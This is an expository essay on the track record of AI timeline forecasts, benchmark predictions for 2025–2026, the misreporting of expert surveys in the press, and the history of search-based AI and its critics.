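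These famous forecasts were more optimistic than the field as a whole. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median was about 2014. That was also too early, but the 42% who named dates after 2022 may still be right. Most early papers gave no date at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish one.

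### Is AI always twenty years away?

A common joke about AI is that it is always about twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this claim on 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the date by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI if they gave one.

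The predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Many fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, including 21 of the 62 predictions that the pair attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to a forecast of this kind. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

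Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the public dataset has no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that records how each person reached the prediction. In that column, "expert authority" means either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, the journalist Darrach counted as an expert, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

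Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

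The groups differ, but this doesn't show which is more accurate. People may choose to work on AGI because they expect it soon.

The cluster around twenty years is also weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast of "within forty years" could mean a range or a deadline, and taking the midpoint of the range turns it into a forecast of twenty years. The predictions that had failed by 2012 had to be fairly short, because a 1980 prediction that AI would take fifty years could not be checked until 2030. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

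In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts reports on the 65 predictions left after it removed duplicates, survey averages and other doubtful entries. People writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits for AGI. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, perhaps because people with exciting forecasts are more likely to announce them.

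In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 in December 2024. Researchers in these surveys have therefore not always answered "twenty years", in which case we could learn nothing about progress from their forecasts. But the last two rounds, at 24 and 18 years, both fall in the range where Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts cluster.

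### Milestones that arrived early, and some that didn't

The best-known underestimate of AI progress in recent decades concerns the board game Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had invented the search method behind the best Go programs, thought a computer might need another ten years to beat a professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it about a year and a half later, in October 2015, according to SMARTmania. Many others had also expected to wait at least a decade, and one Go programmer quoted in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* called the leap "completely unexpected". A writer who had predicted 2035 conceded in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he hadn't allowed for Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go. Forecasters who extend the past rate of progress assume that roughly the same people will keep working in roughly the same way, and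 a well-funded newcomer can suddenly make that assumption wrong.

Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks have missed in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares dates from the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what had happened by the time of the article:

| Task | Forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
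| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2021 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | Not yet |
| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not yet |

Among these tasks, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on writing and code, and most clearly overestimated it on laundry and a video game. Some of the dates are debatable, since people could disagree about whether any system in 2022 answered questions better than an expert. But even forecasters who had the overall pace about right would have been wrong about which tasks came first. That is a problem for forecasts of HLMI, which requires all of the tasks.

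The usual error has also changed, from predicting progress too early to predicting it too late. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder to build than many people expected. ChatGPT came out the following year, and language models improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts had expected, according to Planned Obsolescence. Forecasters who had responded to the optimism of the 2010s by predicting slower progress would have been further off in those years.

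### Scores for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, opened a survey on what would happen in 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The research group Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so for two of the tests the table gives the best score before and after the announcement.

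| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
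| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on three of the five tests, less well on OSWorld and badly on Cybench. They overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold. Their forecast of the three companies' revenue was about half the actual total, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. The companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year, so even with the right starting figure they would have forecast at most $19 billion. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

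Todd scores a more varied set of forecasters and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, yet he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

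The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. The same survey's date for HLMI, when machines can do every task better than people, was 2042. It is odd to expect HLMI twelve years before AI solves a famous problem, unless one thinks people won't solve it by then either.

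Todd attributes part of his error to treating every percentage point as an equal step. At the bottom of a test, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can allow for this by extrapolating the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved), but the result depends heavily on the starting point. The odds roughly doubled between o3's 24% on FrontierMath and the 40.7% at the end of 2025, and another such year would give 60% at the end of 2026. From the earlier 2%, they grew 34-fold, and another such year would give 96%. The second extrapolation turned out far closer, but the 2025 scores gave forecasters little basis for choosing it over the first.

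According to Todd, the AI Futures Project found that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. At a constant pace in that range, an event two years into the scenario would happen three to ten months late. That makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, although it describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. The scenario underestimated revenue. Its leading AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

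Few people score their own predictions for as long as the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since, as Brooks (2025), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, describes. In mid-2026 he retired the tables. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explains that few dated events remain and that many technologies have gone in directions nobody expected. A list of questions from 2018 can become a poor guide to progress even if its author answered every one correctly. More often, long-range forecasts are too vague to score at all, according to Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

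### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

The AI Digest respondents gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says this accuracy would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

Bayes' rule shows why this weakens the inference:

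```
new odds = old odds × P(result if AGI is near) / P(result if AGI is far)
```

If people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later gave a result almost the same probability, that result is weak evidence for either view. Suppose the first group gave a 10% chance to a FrontierMath score of about 40%, and the second group gave 9%. Someone who considered the two views equally likely should, after seeing that score, raise her probability that AGI will come soon from 50% to only 53%.

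Optimists and sceptics about AGI timelines can agree about benchmark scores because their dispute is over what the scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. The tasks in RE-Bench, for instance, are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Epoch also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models are becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but that their usefulness is growing only at the slower rate the sceptics predict.

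AI researchers have previously confused a test with the thing it was supposed to measure. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, its founders believed that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence. Yet someone who correctly predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1997 would have learned very little about when to expect AGI. Benchmarks now cover far more than one game, but they all consist of problems that someone could write down and grade.

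"Later" in the AI Digest survey mostly meant the 2030s, so the tie is little evidence about people who expect AGI in 2050 or beyond. A rougher comparison suggests that such people did worse. The AI Digest respondents predicted FrontierMath's score at the end of 2025 almost exactly, a year ahead. Most LEAP panelists had more recent information, but they expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than was actually reached at the end of 2025. LEAP's experts later gave 2050 as their median year for AGI. This is only one benchmark, but the result is consistent with some late dates coming from an expectation that progress would slow down.

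Revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score, because customers pay for what they find useful. It grew 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even this optimistic group expected, and Epoch considers this a possible exception to Patel's remark. But customers may pay for a tool that makes employees somewhat faster and is still far from replacing them. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

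How much the recent scores should change a forecast therefore depends on the reasoning behind the forecast. Someone who put AGI in 2050 because she expected benchmark progress to stall has been wrong for two years and should move her date earlier, but someone who chose 2050 because he thinks test scores don't translate into work has seen much less evidence against his view. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish progress by "grind", which is fairly predictable because many people's steady work averages out, from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing nobody knows how to predict. They also point out that experts predict best when they make many similar judgements and quickly learn the results. Forecasters get that practice with benchmarks every year, but they have never had feedback on a date for AGI.

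AI Digest's survey for 2026 adds a question on how much AI speeds up people's work. Erdil's side and Lifland's will probably disagree more about this speedup than they do about test scores.

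## How forecasts are reported and received

Most people come across a forecast in a headline or a one-line summary, without seeing the question the forecasters answered. The summary can be wrong even when the question was good, and sometimes the researchers themselves make the mistake.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

In the first round of LEAP, in mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and a household robot can fix the plumbing while it does the dishes. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the real world. The experts' average estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%.

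The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and journalists repeated the claim. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". But the question asked for a share of votes, which is different from the probability of an outcome. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

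To see how far apart the two numbers can be, let *p* be a panelist's own probability that progress will be rapid. Her best estimate of the vote share is

```
share = p × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (share if it is not)
```

The four invented panelists in this table have very different views, but they all answer 23%:

| Panelist | Her chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Her answer |
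|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | — | 23% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
| C | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

A is sure that progress won't be rapid, but thinks nearly a quarter of her colleagues will say it was. D thinks rapid progress is quite likely, but expects half the panel not to recognize it. Only C's answer matches the probability she assigns to rapid progress.

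In November 2025, readers on an effective altruism forum, where many people worry about AI risk, found the error. The institute accepted the criticism and had reworded the report and its announcement by early December. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarized the results that month using the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

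The institute asked indirectly because it wants to score its panelists' accuracy. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. However, the question is easy to misread, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original wording was more accurate than the correction, but nobody can now tell how many did.

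A later survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), came closer to asking for a probability. It used the same scenarios but asked how likely each was to be an expert panel's most common choice. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average and AI experts gave it 16%, well below LEAP's 23%. The wording may explain some of the difference. If a few panelists would call progress rapid whatever happened, they would raise the rapid scenario's share of the vote without making it the most common choice. But the two surveys also had different respondents, and those in the later one saw LEAP's averages before they answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reported the economists' answer as a 14% chance of the scenario "materializing", which again simplifies what they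 were predicting.

Gizmodo's article also wrongly treated the rapid scenario as equivalent to both AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything. Its headline referred to "the average expert", which obscures a wide range of opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

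Still, the headline was broadly right. The faulty question was one of eighteen, and Karger and colleagues concluded from the whole set that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what AI company leaders were warning about. Gizmodo also reported that experts had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022, experts in an earlier study by the institute expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025.

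### An old forecast in a new headline

On October 12, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss dated this revision to January 2026 but did not mention that Kokotajlo had since moved his forecasts earlier twice, in April and August. Anyone who relied on the article would have thought he was becoming more cautious. Four weeks after it appeared, Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027.

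The article also mixes up milestones. Its headline gives 2034 as the date for AGI, but the text gives 2034 for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding systems. Kokotajlo's April forecast of mid-2028 was for an automated coder, so a headline like "Kokotajlo brings AGI forward from 2034 to 2028" would have been just as misleading.

Even the two coding dates are hard to compare. Before April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, so the article's "early 2030s" is closer to the forecast of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median was also not 2027 when the *AI 2027* scenario came out. The article therefore gets its seven-year delay by counting from a date in a scenario to a forecast of superintelligence.

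### Headlines about the AI Impacts survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey got press attention partly because the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved thirteen years closer, to 2047. That date came from a question about tasks. The survey also asked about occupations, and a reporter who used those answers could have written, just as accurately, that researchers expect machines to be able to do every job by 2116. Readers who saw only one date in a headline would not learn about the other.

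AI Impacts asked researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Scientific American ran its article on the survey under the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks". Because the survey measured opinion, the headline could mean either that the questions pushed the answers up or that the researchers are too worried. Tim van Erven, a respondent who later regretted taking part, complained that the scenarios were vague. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but vague questions can push answers down as well as up.

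Another study shows how much such a figure can depend on the way the question is asked. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who saw examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with probabilities, but readers who see only "5%" in a headline won't know that the way the question is asked can affect the answer.

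The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered the fourth round under a headline that translates roughly as "It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", but its article also reported the 56-year gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations.

### The same numbers in different hands

People who worry about an AI catastrophe have good reason to look at the early end of a forecast instead of its median. If safeguards take five years to build, a 10% chance that AI can do everything within four years matters more than whether the median is 2042 or 2047. But readers of AI safety forums don't all expect AGI soon. The reader who first noticed the problem with LEAP's 23% is a sceptic who puts the chance of even the slow scenario by 2030 at well below one in a thousand. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots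 can load the dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could also choose "slow" if they expected less progress than this, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The academic sceptics' best argument is about definitions. Gary Marcus, as Voss quotes him, dismisses claims of imminent AGI as "marketing" by people who never learned what the term originally meant or who have deliberately made the test easier. He is right that a company can claim AGI sooner by setting an easier test. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, adds that advances in narrow abilities don't automatically amount to general intelligence.

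Marcus also uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same measure used by the forecasters he disagrees with. He points out that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index in September with a six-point rise, which he takes as steady progress and not a sudden jump. This doesn't contradict METR's November estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, because Marcus was discussing one public OpenAI model, while METR looked at a series of Anthropic models, including unreleased ones.

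Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, has made a sceptical forecast that people can check soon. In December 2025, he predicted that progress would stall by 2027 because each new generation of chips brings smaller gains. By his figures, one generation tripled performance and the next multiplied it by 2.5, each for 1.7 times the power, so performance per watt rose by 76% and then by only 47%. These figures support a slowdown in hardware, but better software and more chips could make up for it. In November, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next year.

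### Company staff ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,171 signatories in a later count, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

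Their main argument is about competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so the companies will slow down only if they do it together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate a slowdown before the government gets involved. Others wrote about how fast AI was already advancing. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock".

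The statement is a response to short timelines, but it contains no forecast or date. Some signatories expect very capable AI soon. Zhao wrote that the leading companies nearly have AI that can outdo "even the best people" by almost any measure of intelligence. But someone who sees only a 10% chance of this in the next few years could sign for the same reason people buy fire insurance. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement and decided not to sign.

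Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, correctly explained that the statement did not call for a pause. However, the headline describes all the signatories as researchers, although they include many kinds of employees, among them Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Shivam also concluded that the people building AI "are certain" it will keep advancing rapidly, while the statement says only that companies "could be close" to automating research and that the effect is hard to predict. He also credited Dawn Song of Meta with a remark by Laura Weidinger of Google, who had written that *if* AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

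### What governments plan for

A forecast date for AGI is little help to a government that needs to know what will happen to jobs, growth and tax revenue. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a combined 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, close to the recent trend. A journalist could use this survey to report either that economists expect powerful AI or that they expect little change in economic growth.

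The economists defend holding both views by pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Gizmodo quotes a LEAP panelist who makes a similar point, that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it."

Official US projections show even less change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Congressional Budget Office expects about 62.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, almost the same as today. The economists expect 58%, or 55% if AI progress is rapid. About 72% of them support a retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs in industries at high risk of automation, but saw only a 10% chance that the US would introduce one by the end of 2026.

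### Before repeating a forecast

Someone who reads about LEAP's results from spring 2026 might repeat them as "Experts expect AGI in 2050." Checking five things would show what is missing:

- What event does the date refer to? It is the year when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, not the year when someone builds it.
- How did the forecasters define it? The Forecasting Research Institute gives two definitions in the same article. The main text compares AGI with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote compares it with the *top* human performance.
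- When did they answer? The survey closed on May 11, 2026, well before METR's report on Anthropic.
- Who answered? Most of the experts are not computer scientists.
- Does the date depend on a condition? It assumes that the panel will agree on this before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

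## Why exhaustive search fails on open problems

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would soon be chess champion. They had a theory of intelligence to support the prediction. They believed that people and machines both solve problems by searching selectively through possible solutions. The theory also explains why unselective search fails, and critics have used that explanation against AI ever since.

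### Intelligence as search

Newell and Simon (1975) divided the theory into two hypotheses in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The first concerns physical symbol systems, which are machines that store symbols (physical patterns that can stand for things) and combine them into expressions that the machines can create, copy, change and destroy. An ordinary computer is one example, and Newell and Simon thought the human mind was another. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that any large enough symbol system could be organized to be intelligent, and that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a symbol system.

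The second hypothesis is that these systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually points the search in a useful direction but may fail. In a 1973 symposium included in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, the computer scientist Roger Needham gave the example of looking for a letter in the file marked with the sender's name.

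The theory was appealing partly because it solved the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something he doesn't know, or recognize it when he finds it. Newell and Simon answered that a problem consists of a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates, and that a person can have the test without a direct way to generate solutions. Any chess player can recognize checkmate, for example, even though nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves.

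The theory also covered both people and machines. Newell and Simon had based many of the mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, on records of people thinking aloud. By 1975 a few heuristic programs performed at expert level, including one that played checkers and one that worked out chemical structures.

Newell and Simon's weakest evidence was that no school of psychology had offered an alternative specific enough to program. That was a fair point in 1975, but deep learning has since become such an alternative. A neural network runs on a computer, which is a symbol system, but its weights don't stand for things in the way Newell and Simon had in mind. They presented both hypotheses as empirical claims that could turn out to be false.

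### How quickly the possibilities multiply

If a program has *b* choices at every step, there are *b* possible sequences after one step. Each can continue in *b* ways, so there are *b*² sequences after two steps and *b*^*d* after *d* steps. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in an average position. Looking ahead 12 half-moves, six by each side, leads to

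```
35^12 ≈ 3.4 × 10^18 final positions
```

A program searching 200 million positions a second, roughly the speed of IBM's Deep Blue, would need about 540 years to examine all the final positions. The intermediate positions add only 3% to the total.

Faster computers help only a little. A machine that is 1,000 times as fast can search less than two half-moves further ahead in the same time, because two more half-moves multiply the number of positions by 1,225.

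### What pruning can save

A chess program doesn't have to examine every position to find the best move. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is only as good as its worst outcome. If the replies to move A leave the program with scores of 3, 5 and 8, move A is worth 3. If the first reply it examines to move B leaves it with a score of 1, move B is worth at most 1, so the program can skip the other replies to B. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find.

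How much it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it always happens to start with the best one, and *d* is even, the number of final positions it must examine is

```
b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1
```

The two large terms count the positions the program must examine to prove two things. To prove that it can get at least a certain score, it needs one good move at each of its own turns but must check every reply by the opponent. Only the opponent's half of the steps branch, which gives *b*^(*d*/2) positions. To prove that it can't do better, it must check all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each, which gives the same number. The position reached when both sides play their best moves is in both sets, so the formula subtracts one.

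With 12 half-moves, this reduces the work to about 3.7 billion positions, or 18 seconds. But a few more steps undo the gain:

| Half-moves ahead | Final positions, no pruning | Time | Final positions, perfect pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 3 hours | 3.0 × 10^6 | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 540 years | 3.7 × 10^9 | 18 seconds |
| 14 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 660,000 years | 1.3 × 10^11 | 11 minutes |
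| 16 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 800 million years | 4.5 × 10^12 | 6 hours |
| 20 | 7.6 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^15 years | 5.5 × 10^15 | 320 days |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10^37 | 1.8 × 10^21 years | 6.8 × 10^18 | 1,070 years |

Perfect pruning roughly doubles how far a program can look ahead, but the number of positions it must search still grows exponentially with depth. Even a search 24 half-moves deep covers only 12 moves by each side, and many games last 40.

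Real programs come close to this best case. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) cites four chess programs that examined between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions. Programs manage this partly by searching to a shallow depth, remembering which moves looked best, and trying those first in the deeper search.

Chess programs also save work by recognizing positions they have already reached through a different order of moves. Plaat and colleagues found that this cut the smallest possible nine-half-move chess search to about a quarter of its size. But even with perfect pruning, each further half-move multiplies the work by about six on average, so the saving isn't enough to search one half-move deeper.

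### Problems that come without rules

Chess, like the eight-puzzle, at least has exact states, legal moves and a goal test, but most problems outside games and puzzles don't come with any of these.

To search for a plan to persuade her elderly father to stop driving, a woman would first have to describe the present state, but it isn't clear what to include. His eyesight matters, and so may his pride, the bus timetable and something her brother said at Christmas. She also has no list of possible moves. She could talk to his doctor, offer to drive him herself or hide the keys, but she doesn't know how he would react to any of these. Nor is there a clear test of success, because she may decide that she solved the wrong problem if he gives up the car but stops seeing his friends.

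A faster computer wouldn't help her, because she has nothing for it to search. She could write down her guesses about how her father will react, with a probability for each, and have a program search through those. But the plan would be only as good as her guesses, and the search would be larger. If each of 35 possible actions could have ten outcomes, every step would multiply the possibilities by 350.

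Engineers sometimes avoid this difficulty by changing the world to suit the machine. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of automatic aircraft landing systems. These already worked well without AI in the early 1970s, because radio signals gave the plane's exact position and the airport kept the runway clear. To land on an unprepared dirt strip, a system would have to find the strip, tell it apart from a road and notice any cows or potholes.

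Even when a problem has clear rules, the way someone describes it can matter more than the search. Newell and Simon discuss whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. A program could try a vast number of arrangements, but someone who thinks of counting colours hardly needs to search. Each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon acknowledged that changing the description may only replace a search for solutions with a search for good descriptions, and that nobody knew much about how to do that.

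Some unsolved problems can be stated precisely. A mathematician can state a theorem in formal logic, where the legal steps are exact and a proof checker can test each proof. The main obstacle is then the combinatorial explosion in the number of possible sequences of steps, which was enough to make the early theorem-proving programs fail.

### Lighthill's criticism and the replies

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973), named one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, this explosion rapidly cancelled out the benefit of more powerful computers.

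He accepted that heuristics worked, but thought this counted against AI because the heuristics came from people. A chess program's evaluation function, for instance, contained human knowledge of the game, and the computer contributed mostly speed. Even so, the best programs played only at the level of a good club player. He thought a general-purpose problem solver was as remote as ever.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much from general heuristics for theorem proving. He also thought Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs. Their mistakes usually came from failing to examine an important line of play, and less often from misjudging the position at the end of one. He considered finding ways to represent knowledge of the world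 in a program the harder problem. He had bet £250 that chess programs would do better by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program that year.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland answered the complaint about human knowledge in the same symposium, which Chilton Computing reproduces. He thought it didn't matter who supplied the heuristics, since one of the aims of AI research was to find out how to express and use such knowledge. But he admitted that no one was close to making a program that could create its own heuristics.

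This admission matters more than who noticed the combinatorial explosion first. If people have to write the heuristics for every subject, a general-purpose machine requires an enormous amount of human work. Lighthill was right that the general-purpose programs of his time performed poorly, but he had little basis for predicting whether machines would learn to guide themselves. His report nevertheless led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

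### Dreyfus and the part of thinking that isn't search

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized the theory on other grounds in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that a good chess player first notices which part of the board matters and only then counts through particular sequences of moves, whereas a program could do only the counting. Outside chess, he thought, people rely on bodily skills and a general sense of the situation that nobody could write down as a complete set of facts and rules.

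Seymour Papert of MIT responded in a 1968 memo, accusing Dreyfus of a "budget of fallacies". By then the MIT program Mac Hack had beaten Dreyfus at chess, to the delight of his opponents. The game showed that a program could play better than he did, but not that people play chess the way programs do.

Newell and Simon later offered a better answer, though they didn't mention Dreyfus by name. They agreed that grandmasters search very little, seldom exploring more than a hundred branches when a program might explore a million. They explained this by memory. A master can recognize perhaps 50,000 board patterns, each of which suggests suitable moves. If they are right, a machine could also do what Dreyfus described as noticing. Their answer is less convincing for his argument about everyday life, where it is hard to say what the patterns would be or how anyone would list them.

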